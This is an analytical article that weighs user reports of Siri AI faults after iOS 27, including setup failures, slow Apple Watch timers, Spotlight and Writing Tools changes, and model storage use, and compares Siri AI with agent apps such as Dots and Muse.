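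Mayo's distinction between bugs and unmade promises can be hard to apply to health requests. In the passages Tsai reproduces from the September announcement, Apple doesn't promise that Siri AI will do everything the old Siri did. But Apple did say in the announcement that Siri AI draws on personal context to find things across "messages, emails, photos, and more", and a user might well assume that "more" includes a workout recorded on an Apple Watch.

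Other complaints are easier to classify. One user on the MacRumors Forums asked how often the front door had opened that day and didn't get an answer. Apple's sample commands covered whether a door was locked, which only requires its current state. A count for the whole day requires a history, and nothing in those commands suggests that Siri keeps one. The missing answer is disappointing, but it isn't evidence of a malfunction. The same is true of a failed attempt in September to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, a feature Apple had said would come "soon". The failure to add eggs is much stronger evidence of a malfunction, since the old Siri could add them and Apple had advertised the command.

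### Setups that never finished

Some people complained about Siri AI without ever managing to use it. Often there was no fault, and a phone that still had the old Siri on 20 September might have been working as Apple intended. Mayo and MacDailyNews both describe a waitlist in the week after the release, so the September rollout involved a queue as well as a staged release. TechRadar's *If you installed iOS 27 expecting Apple's new Siri* also warned readers that they faced "another waitlist".

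During the summer, nitram1872 tried to set up Siri AI on an iPhone 16 Pro. After the tester chose the new version, Settings stayed on the message "Adding support for Siri is in progress", and the phone fell back to a version of Siri from before Apple Intelligence, older than the one it had been using. The tester had 106 GB of free storage and a good Wi-Fi connection, and left the phone plugged in overnight. Waiting doesn't explain the problem, which began with the second developer beta and was still there four days into the sixth.

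Albert, the Apple engineer, replied that this message usually means the phone has stopped downloading the AI models and other files it needs. He suggested checking the free space, turning off Low Power Mode, and leaving the phone locked and charging on strong Wi-Fi for about an hour. None of this helped, and he later referred to a "known issue". This complaint is better supported than most of the others because an Apple employee recognised the fault. However, he diagnosed it remotely, and Apple published no cause in the thread.

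Others in the thread had the same trouble, with no obvious pattern in which devices were affected. An iPhone 15 Pro Max was stuck from the first beta to the fifth, while its owner's iPad worked with the same settings. Another tester's iPad ran Siri AI in the first two betas but got stuck after an update to the fifth, while an iMac on the same account and network finished its setup in two or three days. A defective account or a slow connection would presumably have affected both devices.

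Unlike most of the beta threads, *iOS 27 beta 3/4: Siri AI never enrolls* shows that a problem survived into the finished software. Apple Support had said that the release would solve it, but on 15 September, the day after the release, the user reported that it hadn't. Siri AI had never started on their iPhone 15 Pro, although they had reset the settings, tried several networks and created a new Apple account in the United States. During the beta, the progress indicator for search indexing had also stuck at the same percentage for more than a day. The old Siri answered normally when the phone's region was set to Ukraine, but with the region set to the United States, where Siri AI is available, the phone reacted to "Hey Siri" and then did nothing, which left the user with no working assistant.

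The author concludes that the download is no longer to blame and that the phone never completes its enrolment in Siri AI. The evidence is that the Apple Intelligence files had grown from 3.38 GB during the beta to 6.78 GB, and that the system log kept recording that no enrolment was pending. The log entries are a useful clue, but the file size is less convincing because the same phone had earlier offered to download about 9.5 GB of "intelligence tools". The phone had about 71% of the files if 9.5 GB was the total, or slightly more than half if it was in addition to the 3.38 GB. The finished version may need less space than the beta did, but these figures don't rule out an incomplete download.

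The September waitlist also complicates the matter, because one day after the release Siri AI could have been inactive on a phone that was still waiting for access. The waitlist is unlikely to explain problems in the months before that, or a phone that stopped responding to spoken requests altogether.

In *Experience with Siri AI*, a forum thread about the first beta, one tester couldn't get conversations to sync between a Mac and an iPhone, and listed a "bunch of broken stuff" in the interface after half an hour of use. The same tester also wrote, "Wow, the answers are great so far."

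### How common the faults were

The posts are good evidence that these faults existed. Several are specific enough for someone else to try to reproduce the problem, and the connection error appears in Viticci's column, on the developer forum and in Mayo's collection. But Mayo doesn't say how many posts he read or how many fell into each category, and a count of complaints can't give a failure rate without the number of Siri AI users who had none.

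The number of complaints about a fault doesn't show how many people it has affected, because the share of affected people who post is unknown. Suppose that 200 people post about missing alarms. The fault has affected 4,000 people if one in 20 of them posts, but 400,000 if one in 2,000 does. That share probably also depends on the fault, since an assistant that denies an alarm exists makes a better story than one that takes two seconds longer than it used to, even if the delay is far more common.

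Three readers commented under the MacDailyNews article. Nick was unimpressed. Another found Siri AI "pretty solid so far" and now used it for most random questions in place of other chatbots, and the third thought it a bit slow but much better than before. MacDailyNews itself called the improvement huge. An article that collected only complaints could quote Nick accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of this group. Three commenters are also too few to represent iPhone owners in general.

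Apple's bug-reporting system gives a slightly better idea of how many people had the problem. It marked both reports linked to the iPhone 15 Pro that never enrolled with "More than 10 similar reports", so the problem was not limited to one defective phone. The label gives no upper limit, and it leaves out anyone who didn't know how to file a report or didn't bother to.

Later articles don't necessarily add independent evidence. BGR published Persaud's and Stinson's pieces within two days of each other in November. On 27 November it published *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (Adorno, 2026), which includes Siri AI among the annoyances. Adorno had called iOS 27 "refreshingly polished" in September. BGR's tags for all three articles give social media as the source of the idea. Persaud also described her own experience, so her piece is more than a summary of posts. But an editor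 who looks for topics people already complain about will keep publishing articles about complaints, whether or not the faults are becoming more common. The articles' dates also don't show when the faults occurred. Stinson's article appeared eight weeks after the release, and some of the Reddit posts in it may be considerably older.

Similar collections appeared long before Siri AI. In March 2025, Tom's Guide's *Users complain that Siri can’t answer even the most basic questions* reported on a Reddit post about the old Siri, which couldn't answer "What month is it?" The site tried the question on an iPhone 15 Pro Max and an iPhone 16 Pro Max, and Siri failed on both, although it could give the full date. This confirmed that the problem was real, but estimating how many users had it would have required a much larger test, on phones whose owners had not complained.

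## Accounts from Apple Watch users

Nacer's September list already included slow replies on the Apple Watch. A delay does more harm there than on a phone, because people mostly talk to a watch when their hands are busy, and they ask it for small things. The Verge's *Siri AI makes the Apple Watch finally feel like a wrist computer*, a favourable piece about the summer beta, describes the old Siri as useful "mostly as a way to set timers when my hands are full". In TechRadar's *It’s the most convenient way to interact with Siri*, David Clark, Apple's senior director of software engineering for watchOS, gives the example of a shopper with full hands who asks the watch which ingredients a recipe needs.

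Setting a timer by hand on the watch takes a few taps and perhaps ten seconds. If Siri takes 20, speaking is worthwhile only when the user's hands are too messy to tap. The countdown may also start late. If it starts when Siri finishes processing the request instead of when the user stops speaking, a five-minute timer with a 20-second delay rings after five minutes and 20 seconds. That hardly matters for tea but can for a soft-boiled egg. A delay is harmless for a reminder, but if the request fails silently, the user may find out only after forgetting the task.

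### Dave Pearson's timers

Dave Pearson, a programmer who blogs as davep, published the most detailed of these accounts on 24 September, ten days after the release. He uses Siri almost only for daily timers and reminders, which had been "near-instant". He credits their speed to a fairly recent change that let the watch handle speech by itself.

After he updated his devices, a successful request took "getting on for 20 seconds", and more often than not Siri failed to do what he asked. Sometimes it said that his main device wasn't available, though he gives the wording from memory. He took this to mean his iPhone, which was in his pocket each time. At other times the watch showed that it was busy for a long time, then stopped without doing anything. Speaking directly to the iPhone didn't help. It also took a long time and either produced no result or eventually said that Siri wasn't working.

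If fewer than half of attempts succeed, setting one timer takes more than two attempts on average. At about 20 seconds per attempt, that is more than 40 seconds for a task that used to be almost instant.

Pearson's experience of the new software as a whole had been "pretty favourable", and the new Siri was the part he had been looking forward to. He had bought an iPhone 16 Pro partly because Apple promised Apple Intelligence for it. His account is better evidence of a regression than most complaints because he compares the same everyday commands before and after the update. But he doesn't say how many requests he made or which watches he owns, and "20 seconds or so" sounds like an estimate.

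The old Siri's speed also varied between users. In *Apple Watch Siri annoyance setting timer* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, the owner of an Apple Watch SE 3 asked for a 20-minute timer. The words appeared correctly on the screen, but Siri then asked, "For how long?" The same command had worked perfectly until the previous year's update, but after it this happened almost every time.

### How the watch sets a five-minute timer

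Apple requires at least a Series 9, Ultra 2 or SE 3 watch paired with at least an iPhone 15 Pro for Siri AI. watchOS 27 itself works with an iPhone 11, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Releases watchOS 27 Beta Ahead of Siri AI Rollout*, so someone with a new watch and an old phone can install the update without getting Siri AI. That person presumably keeps the old, quick timers.

MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) describes Siri AI on the watch as relying on a nearby iPhone for processing, which is why the phone is required. The table follows the request "set a timer for five minutes" along the old and new routes. The new route is partly an inference from how the iPhone generally handles requests.

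| Stage | Old on-device route | Route with Siri AI | What Apple has documented about the new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | The watch does it | The watch or the iPhone does it | Not which device |
| Reaching the iPhone | Unnecessary | The watch passes the request to the iPhone | The need for a paired iPhone, and that "some features" need it nearby |
| Working out the instruction | The watch does it | A model on the iPhone or on Apple's servers does it | That Siri AI relies on server models, but not whether a timer needs one |
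| Returning the instruction | Unnecessary | The iPhone sends it to the watch | Nothing specific |
| Starting the countdown | The watch does it | Presumably the watch does it | Not whether the countdown allows for the delay |
| Confirming it | The watch replies | The watch replies, sometimes with a voice produced on the iPhone | The use of newer iPhones for the new voices |

The last row comes from Apple's watchOS 27 release notes, which iClarified (2026) reproduced. According to the notes, the more expressive voices use models on a paired iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro or later iPhone.

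The old route could start a timer even with the phone switched off. The request may now need a working connection between watch and phone, another between phone and server, and a server with spare capacity. These steps shouldn't normally add 20 seconds, because sending a short message between a watch and a phone, or to a data centre and back, usually takes a fraction of a second, and a model can write such a short instruction quickly. A 20-second wait looks more like software trying to connect to something that doesn't respond, and perhaps retrying.

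Pearson's iPhone also failed when he spoke to it directly, which narrows down the cause a little. The watch's message about his main device suggests a broken link between watch and phone, but a fault on the phone, or between the phone and Apple's servers, would explain both failures. The watch might report the phone as unavailable because no reply came back in time. Apple's troubleshooting page for Siri on the Watch starts with the internet connection, but a good connection on the watch wouldn't fix a phone that can't complete requests.

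It is less clear what happens when the phone is at home and the watch has its own mobile connection. A developer asked about this on Apple's forum, in *Are supported Apple Watch models able to access SiriAI*, and also asked whether Siri AI could do anything on the watch alone. Some testers of the July beta found that Siri would not set even timers or reminders when the phone was out of range. Anyone with a supported watch could check the released version by switching off the iPhone and asking the watch for a timer.

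The watch can run some AI features alone. Apple lists Workout Buddy, which gives spoken encouragement during exercise, as working without an iPhone nearby. Apple also gave processing power as a reason for leaving out older watches. Cait Dooley, who works on marketing for the Watch, told TechRadar that Siri AI and other new features work best on the Series 9 and later. A MacRumors commenter couldn't see why older models were excluded if the iPhone does the processing. The watch may do more of the processing than the commenter assumed, but Dooley didn't tell TechRadar which part.

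### "Clock app not installed"

Mayo also collected social media complaints about timers that started late and about Siri saying the Clock app wasn't installed. Testers had seen similar messages in July.

The message may appear because the two devices organize their timer apps differently. On the iPhone, timers are part of the Clock app, while the Watch has traditionally had separate apps for timers, alarms and the stopwatch. If the iPhone interprets the request, it might try to use the Clock app on the watch, where no such app exists. This is a guess, but it would explain why a watch could fail to handle a timer request while its connection to the phone was fine.

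A July test fits that explanation. MacStories' *watchOS 27* describes timers as "impossible" on the watch after the update that added Siri AI. Yet on the same watch, Siri found a friend's web address in messages to the reviewer's wife, and the seat numbers for a comedy show. Those requests are much harder than setting a timer, and they need personal data that is probably on the phone. So the watch could evidently reach the phone at least some of the time, and a poor connection doesn't easily explain timers that never worked.

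Other requests in that test often failed or timed out, and Siri sometimes interrupted the reviewer. The reviewer found it strange that these bugs didn't occur on the iPhone. Both incidents left someone in a kitchen without a timer, but Pearson's phone did fail, so his trouble in September may have had a different cause from the timer fault in July.

### Zac Hall's summer

Siri AI came to the Apple Watch in the third beta, on 6 July, four weeks after the first iPhone testers could try it. That left 10 weeks for testing before the September release, compared with 14 on the iPhone.

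Zac Hall, a senior editor at 9to5Mac, had been looking forward to Siri AI on the Apple Watch. In June, in *Siri AI will make the Apple Watch a fully-fledged AI wearable*, he called it the biggest change to the Watch in a long time. *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch* (Hall, 3 September 2026) describes Siri in July and August as "remarkably unusable", and bad enough for him to advise people to hold off on updating. It was slow and at times couldn't set an alarm or create a reminder. Workouts, text messages and household devices were affected too. For cooking, he suggested taking at least 30 seconds off the timer to allow for the wait, which only works if the delay is roughly the same each time.

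After two months without signs of improvement, Hall half expected Apple to put the old Siri back on the Watch. Within a few days of the eighth beta's arrival, he thought all his problems were fixed. He called it "a night-and-day difference" but warned that others might still have trouble. He particularly liked using the watch to answer his eight-year-old son's questions.

In the top comment under the 9to5Mac article, a reader called JanK reported that responses were still slow on an Apple Watch Ultra 2 and said the latest beta hadn't solved the problem. The eighth beta therefore didn't fix every watch. Eight people had liked the comment, though they may not have had the same problem.

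Hall wrote 11 days before the release and Pearson 10 days after it, so both could be right. Apple's servers may have slowed down as more people got access, or Pearson's phone may have had a fault that Hall's didn't. A general server failure seems less likely, because most of Pogue's requests in late September went well, including one he made through his watch. But a server problem could have been brief or regional, and neither Hall nor Pearson describes checking for one.

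### Favourable accounts, and how far a few accounts go

Several people had good results on the Watch during the same summer that Hall had problems. One commenter at MacRumors asked for a healthier ice cream recipe, then had Siri add the ingredients to a grocery list in Reminders and save the recipe in Notes, all with the phone several rooms away. The task was similar to Apple's own family recipe demonstration, and it worked on the first beta that included the feature. The Verge's test, as summarised in eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* (2026), also went fairly well. Siri handled reminders, follow-up questions and searches of personal information, though it was sometimes slow, needed careful wording, or sent the user to the phone.

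Siri AI can also extend a timer on the watch, whereas the previous Siri could start or cancel one but not add time. In an example from Notebookcheck, a user with 4 minutes and 42 seconds left asks for two more minutes, and Siri AI changes the countdown to 6 minutes and 42 seconds. The old version would have asked for a new total. This is a real improvement when requests go through quickly, but it would have been of little use to Pearson.

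These accounts show that Siri AI could carry out a multi-step request from a watch, but couldn't reliably set a timer on some watches. Pearson's account also shows that the problem existed in the finished software for at least one person who had previously had no trouble. Like the complaints on social media, these accounts don't show how often Siri AI fails.

Setting ten timers on one watch, timing each reply with a stopwatch and noting each failure would give a better idea of the delay than any of these accounts. Repeating the test with the phone in a pocket, in another room and switched off would help to locate the cause. On 26 October, six weeks after the release, Apple issued a Watch software update that it said would bring faster replies, according to *Apple Releases watchOS 27.2 With Siri AI Improvements and Faster Responses* (Levytam, 2026). A user like Pearson, who asks for the same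 few things every day and remembers how long they used to take, would be well placed to judge the update.

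## Changes to search, text editing and storage

Reports of a slow watch are hard to check because the watch may be fast again the next day. Other complaints concern the new software's design or size, which anyone with a supported device can check in a few minutes. It is harder to judge whether these changes are regressions, meaning that something works worse than it did in the earlier version or no longer works at all. People often call a new layout a step backward when they only need a couple of weeks to get used to it. The complaints that matter most are therefore about tasks that have become impossible or now always take more steps.

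### Finding a file or a contact

Spotlight used to be mainly a search box. According to MacRumors, a combined interface for searching and asking Siri has replaced it on the iPhone. MacRumors' *Rich Siri Conversations in macOS 27 Can Be Started in Spotlight* (2026) reported from Apple's June presentation that Command-Space still opens Spotlight on the Mac, now with Siri AI built in.

The main complaint is that Spotlight now shows only one result. According to *Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27*, it used to show all the files, contacts and apps it found, but users now have to do something extra to see the rest. The article gives no example and doesn't specify whether this happens on every device or with every search.

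Suppose someone types "Anna" to find Anna's phone number, an invoice with her name on it, or her website. With the old list, each took three steps: open Spotlight, type the name, and choose the result. If the new version shows only the phone number, finding the number still takes three steps, but finding the invoice takes at least four. The steps to reach the website are harder to count because people can now type questions in the same box. Siri AI might save a step by directly answering a question about Anna's opening hours, but that wouldn't help someone who wanted the site itself.

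How much this matters depends on what people search for. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* describes its writer often using Spotlight to open apps by typing their names. The first result will nearly always be the right one, so the change barely affects this use. Someone who types a client's name to see everything they have on that client now needs an extra step every time to get the whole list. For that person the change is a regression, if the article describes it correctly.

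The two Spotlight designs are easy to compare because turning Siri AI off restores the old one. Running ten searches in each and counting the taps would settle most of the argument over the new design. The test should wait until indexing is complete, because files that Spotlight hasn't indexed yet could wrongly seem to be missing because of the new design.

Apple (2026) said in June that it had rebuilt search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail to make it more stable and efficient, and to help people find "exactly what they are looking for". MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) adds that Apple rebuilt the search index for Siri AI and made it more comprehensive. A better index should put the right result first more often, so showing only one result should be less of a problem. But Apple could still show the other results, and its explanation doesn't cover why it hides them.

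Several reviewers like the combined interface. In his July MacStories column, Viticci approved of having Spotlight and Siri in one place that he could reach from any app and still use to open apps and documents. Mayo wrote on bzamayo that calling up Siri AI for trivia was "way more convenient" than a web search. Mayo was praising it for asking questions, so that praise and the complaint about finding files could both be right.

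### The new swipe and the "Ask Siri" items

Swiping from the top centre of the iPhone's screen now opens Siri and search. So the people on Nacer's list who missed their notifications can still reach them, apparently by starting the swipe further to the side. In July, Engadget found the new gesture cramped because two other swipes also start at the top edge.

The gesture has a clear benefit, however. In *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* (Jain), a former iPhone user who had switched to Android describes it as a small change that brings Spotlight and Siri AI into any app. (The Dynamic Island is the black area around the front camera, which also displays alerts.) The Techlicious reviewer liked that Siri's replies now appear in the Dynamic Island instead of taking over the whole screen, so people can carry on with what they were doing.

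This looks more like a change some users dislike than a regression. Notifications take the same number of swipes as before, and most people will probably learn the new position. The cramped layout would be a lasting problem for someone who still opens the wrong thing after a month, perhaps because they use the phone with one hand and can't aim the swipe accurately.

Apple has also added "Ask Siri" to many of the menus that open when a user presses or right-clicks on something. The article on the Ukrainian site calls this redundant, since people can already use a button, their voice or the swipe. But the menu command may help Siri AI work out what a user is referring to. If someone asks "What does this mean?", choosing the command from the menu of a selected paragraph could make it clear that "this" is the paragraph. An extra menu line is a small drawback by itself, but it would be a bigger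 one if it made a command that people use every day harder to find.

### Correcting text

Some users report problems with Proofread, the command for correcting spelling and grammar in Writing Tools, Apple's AI text-editing features. According to *Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27*, Proofread is often missing from the menu. A request to correct mistakes can also make the software write new text instead of only fixing the errors.

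The article also reports that Apple has removed the count of corrections and the controls for moving between them, so users now have to read the whole text to find out what has changed. For example, suppose the software makes 12 corrections to a 600-word letter, and one wrongly changes "Jon" to "John". With the old controls, the writer could check those 12 places and would probably notice the name. Now the writer has to reread all 600 words, which takes about three minutes, and may still miss the error because "John" looks normal. To be sure of finding it, they would have to compare the letter with the original.

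A rewrite is riskier still because the changes could be anywhere, and a smoother sentence may have lost a word such as "usually" that the writer chose deliberately. The safest workaround is to keep a copy of the original and compare the two versions in a word processor that marks the differences.

The loss of the review controls is a regression that practice won't make up for, and it looks deliberate. The disappearing command looks more like a bug. In *Writing tools*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complains that the tools used to be a separate menu choice and worked well, but now appear intermittently, sometimes on the keyboard and sometimes in the right-click menu. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team asked for a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. The request suggests that Apple didn't mean to remove the command, but it is weak evidence because such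 replies are fairly standard.

Apple may expect people to need Proofread less. In June it announced automatic proofreading, which suggests spelling and grammar corrections as people type, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026). This suits someone writing an email from scratch, but it may be less useful to someone who pastes in a report written elsewhere if the software doesn't check pasted text. Pasting in a paragraph with deliberate mistakes would show whether it does.

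Apple apparently planned the move toward writing new text. In May, MacRumors' *Apple Expanding AI Writing Tools With Grammar Checker in iOS 27* (2026) passed on a Bloomberg report that Apple was testing a version of Writing Tools that did more rewriting and text generation, with a separate grammar checker. BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone* praises the new tools for taking account of how the user writes and who will read the message. This helps someone who wants a draft, but does little for someone who only wants the commas checked in a finished letter.

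Mac users may be able to find out how the software handled a particular request in Apple Intelligence Reports, which record what the AI features have done but are hard to read without help. The Eclectic Light Company's *AI* (2026), an index of articles on Howard Oakley's Mac site, includes one from October on how these reports record proofreading. A report might therefore show whether "fix the mistakes" led to proofreading or new writing.

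### How much space the models take

In March 2025, Apple said the on-device models for Apple Intelligence needed up to 7 GB of storage. Mac users could avoid this by turning Apple Intelligence off, according to MacRumors' *Apple No Longer Hiding Apple Intelligence Storage Space Info in macOS 15.4* (2025). iOS 27 and macOS 27 Golden Gate no longer have that switch. In September, Sellers (2026) noted in *Apple Intelligence is taking up to 30GB (or more) on some Macs* that an updated Mac downloads the models the next time it connects to the internet, and the owner can't prevent it.

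Better features might justify the extra storage that larger models need. The missing switch is a regression, because people who don't want the features could previously get the space back and now have no Apple-supported way to do so.

Apple currently says Apple Intelligence uses up to 14 GB of storage on Macs with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory, and up to 8 GB on other supported Macs. Many owners see much higher figures in the Storage section of Settings. The table combines readings from MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence is eating up to 30GB on some Macs* (2026) with one from the technology writer Kirk McElhearn, whom Tsai quotes.

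| Mac | Apple's stated maximum | Reading in Settings | Reading as a multiple of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 iMac (McElhearn) | 14 GB | 32.22 GB | 2.3 |
| M3 Pro MacBook Pro | 14 GB | 24.35 GB | 1.7 |
| M3 MacBook Air | 14 GB | 22.42 GB | 1.6 |
| M4 Pro Mac mini | 14 GB | 20.67 GB | 1.5 |
| M1 MacBook Air and MacBook Neo | 8 GB | About 14 GB | About 1.8 |

McElhearn's laptop showed nearly 34 GB, about 1.6 GB more than his iMac. He couldn't see why Macs with the same system, and even the same processor, would differ. The reading for the M3 MacBook Air comes from a late beta, but McElhearn's readings came after the release, so unfinished software doesn't explain the problem.

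Part of the explanation may be that the Settings figure is misleading. In a test by AppleInsider that MacDailyNews describes, Settings listed 27.59 GB for Apple Intelligence. After the tester deleted the main folder of models, the figure fell by 24.5 GB to 3.07 GB, but free disk space rose by only about 14 GB, leaving a gap of about 10 GB. Settings might be counting some files twice, or the Mac might have started using the space for something else, such as downloading the models again. Apple's stated maximum is also 14 GB, which suggests that the Settings figure is too high.

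Other methods give different figures for the models' size. Heer (2026), in *Apple*, a post about Apple's instructions for turning these features off, added up the model folders on his Mac and got roughly 18 GB. Oakley, quoted by Tsai, thinks the models could take as little as 10 GB but are more likely to take around 30 GB, on top of about 28 GB for the system. He seems to have based this on the free space Macs lost after the update. If so, double counting in Settings can't be the whole explanation, although an update can also leave temporary files behind. Apple hasn't said whether its 14 GB is meant to match the figure in Settings.

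The amount matters most on the cheapest Macs, which come with 256 GB of storage. Oakley's two figures add up to 58 GB, or 23% of that disk. Heer doesn't object to local models, but he thinks Apple is "stingy" to sell Macs with so little storage if the models are now a core part of the system.

On iPhones the amounts are smaller and closer to what Apple promised. Ubergizmo's *Apple Intelligence Storage Issues Spark User Backlash On Mac And iPhone* (2026) gives about 14 GB for the iPhone Air, iPhone Duo, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro, and up to 8 GB for other supported models. These figures are Apple's requirements, not measurements. The iPhone 15 Pro that never enrolled in Siri AI used 6.78 GB, which is within the limit, but its download may have been incomplete. MacDailyNews found no widespread reports of inflated figures on iPhones or iPads. On a 128 GB iPhone 15 Pro, 8 GB is about 6%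 of the storage, which matters mainly when the phone is nearly full.

These figures cover Apple Intelligence as a whole, with no separate measurement for Siri AI. Separating it may be impossible because several features, including Writing Tools, can use the same model. Siri AI's share could be fairly small, since most of its requests seem to go to Apple's servers. But better dictation depends on the most advanced on-device model, which the devices in the 14 GB group use. That model perhaps takes up roughly the extra 6 GB, and Siri AI is one of the features that benefit from it.

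Turning Siri AI off doesn't remove the model files. AppleInsider's *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27* describes deleting the main folder by hand, which involves restarting the Mac in recovery mode. *This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS, but think twice* (Mendes, October 2026) covers a free program advertised as recovering 12 GB or more. Apple supports neither method, and the Mac may download the models again, so it is sensible to make a backup first and check the free space again a few days later.

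## How Siri AI compares with AI agent apps

Most complaints from the first weeks are about Siri AI failing at tasks it is meant to do, with problems such as connection errors and missing alarms. Some critics object instead that Apple designed it to do too little. They compare it with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using apps, websites or accounts. Bug fixes won't satisfy these critics, because Siri AI still wouldn't fill in an insurance form on a website. A Siri AI that could book flights might satisfy them, even if it still made mistakes.

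### The argument that Apple still trails

Hindustan Times' *Apple finally built a smarter Siri* (2026) was published two days after the release. Its headline continues, "It still hasn't caught up in the AI race." The article says two agent apps, Instinct from a startup and Muse from Meta, are "stealing Siri's thunder." It is apparently a Wall Street Journal reprint. Bilanz's *Darum hinkt Apple im KI-Wettlauf noch immer hinterher* (2026), a German version by the Journal's Rolfe Winkler, has the same subheading and photo caption, so the two count as one opinion.

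Winkler grants that Siri finally works like ChatGPT. But while Apple was building it, a new class of assistants appeared that can do the same and also book trips, complete online forms, cancel appointments and file customer service complaints. He thinks many people want this from AI. These assistants have raised the standard, which puts pressure on John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, to turn Siri from a chatbot into an agent.

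This argument compares what the products can do, which doesn't show how often an agent books the right flight. Muse was apparently only a week or two old at the time, so nobody had much experience of its reliability. Winkler also assumes there is demand, but Siegler (2026) points out in *The AI Assistant Wars* that earlier assistants of this kind never caught on. Siegler thinks the new ones have a better chance because they suggest things to do, so the user doesn't face an empty text box.

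In a passage Tsai quotes, Cunningham compared Siri AI with Copilot and Google's AI answers and called Apple both "behind" and "caught up". These descriptions are consistent because Apple now has something usable of that kind, but its rivals had it first.

### Weaker models and no agent mode

Viticci has two complaints about Siri AI. The first is that Apple's models are weak. In July he wrote that they felt two years old, and in September he put them "vastly behind" those of four American labs on benchmarks. The second is that Siri AI has no agent mode, so he can't give up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or another agent called Hermes. A stronger model would improve Siri AI's answers, but it wouldn't by itself let Siri AI work through a long task on the web.

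He ran into the second problem when he asked Siri AI to add a frame to his latest screenshot with a small program he had made in Apple's Shortcuts app. According to the July column in MacStories, Siri AI picked the wrong screenshot and then told him it couldn't perform two actions in a row. When he asked it to copy the screenshot to the clipboard instead, it asked him to confirm and then said it couldn't do that either.

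Siri AI can sometimes chain actions, so "can't perform two actions in a row" is too strong as a general description. Apple's family recipe example takes four operations, and one beta tester had Siri add a recipe's ingredients to Reminders and save the recipe in Notes. The more basic limit, which Mayo describes on bzamayo, is that Siri AI can do something only if a developer has built an action for it, even in Apple's own apps and settings. An agent that can click and type on a website doesn't need anyone to build an action first.

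In another of Viticci's examples, he wanted to know when his team had taken time off the previous summer, which he knew was in an old email. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, found the weeks in one minute. Siri AI found only a vague mention of a colleague recharging. Apple built personal context for this kind of search, so Siri AI's failure here belongs with the complaints about reliability.

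*I spent a week with Siri AI*, a beta tester's article in Tom's Guide, compares Siri AI with Google's Gemini. Gemini could turn a PDF of a car's window sticker into an infographic of the specifications and price, but Siri AI couldn't. The tester also complains that Siri AI automates tasks only in native apps, and considers Gemini's version of this feature the "gold standard".

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a command. They are part of ChatGPT, so existing users don't need to install another app. Siegler thinks the product is well made but finds OpenAI's messaging muddled.

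Muse, a separate app, was still the most popular app in Apple's App Store a month after its launch, according to Siegler, who finds it impressively good given that it started without a top-level model. Sora, an earlier OpenAI app, held first place for only a few days. Meta can also promote Muse through its other products, which have billions of users. But installing an app is quick, and the ranking doesn't show how many people still gave Muse tasks in the second week.

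Siegler thinks Siri AI is better than the old Siri but "is no Muse or Dots". Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the podcast where they discussed this, considers Apple the dark horse because people get Siri AI on their devices without having to do anything. Siegler finds that hard to dispute.

### Arranging a dinner

Suppose four friends have agreed by email to have dinner on Friday at a place near the station that serves vegetarian food, and one of them asks an assistant to arrange it. The table shows which steps each product can perform, according to Apple and the press. Nobody tested the products on this task. The entries for Muse rely mostly on Winkler, who describes agent apps as a group, so some may be wrong if Muse can't do everything on his list.

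| Step | Siri AI | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the emails and the details | Yes, in Apple's Mail app | Probably, with a connected email account | Yes |
| Look for a restaurant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book the table | Only if a booking app offers the action | Probably, through the restaurant's website | Probably, since agent apps fill in online forms |
| Put it in the calendar | Yes | Unclear | Probably, since agent apps can cancel appointments |
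| Tell the others | Drafts an email | Sends an email | Drafts an email, and may send it |
| React if someone cancels on Thursday | Waits for a new request | Possibly, since it can act unprompted | Possibly, since it is proactive |

The main difference is that a Siri AI user would probably have to book the restaurant themselves, through a website or by phone. Apple lists two features that help with related tasks. One suggests calendar events from conversations in Mail, and the other shows relevant information, such as a confirmation code, when the user calls a business.

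The agents save the user work, but they have more chances to make a mistake before anyone checks. If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the agent gets the whole dinner right 74% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 94%. An agent may notice and correct some of its own mistakes, which would raise these numbers. With Siri AI, the user sees the date and the restaurant before acting on them, and would probably notice if it had picked the wrong day. This check matters more for a restaurant booking than for a shopping list, because a table on the wrong night may cost someone a deposit.

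### App actions that Apple promised

Siri AI could handle more of the dinner task, and many other tasks, if other companies connected their apps to it. Tsai quotes Apple's list of actions that would come "soon", which included adding a restaurant recommendation to Tripsy, a travel planner, as well as the Outlook and Notability actions.

Siri AI's partial support for WhatsApp can confuse users, who may send a message by voice and then expect Siri AI to be able to read the reply. The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple’s new Siri AI* (2026), a New York Times report from the week before the release, found that Siri AI couldn't find any WhatsApp messages because it had no access to them. People could still send messages, as Apple said. Sending uses an action that developers had set up for the old Siri, and those actions still work, as do requests for a ride from Uber or Lyft.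 Searching old messages requires developers to adopt Apple's new framework.

Gmail wasn't working with Siri AI either. When asked to order paper towels, Siri AI opened Amazon's shopping app and searched for them but didn't place the order. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told the Times that such mixed support is the worst outcome, because people who don't know what will work "end up not doing it".

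These companies have reasons to withhold support for Siri AI. Google and Amazon would rather have customers talk to their own assistants, Gemini and Alexa+. Smaller developers may worry about losing the chance to sell their own AI features. Some developers have added support anyway. In July, Viticci used Siri AI to create a note in the writing app Drafts in seconds.

There is little good evidence on whether the promised actions arrived during the autumn. On 24 November, *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps* (Faisal, 2026) said third-party actions were in a developer preview, which would mean many were still unfinished. But it also dated the start of Siri AI's rollout to 23 November, ten weeks after it began, so it may be wrong about the preview too.

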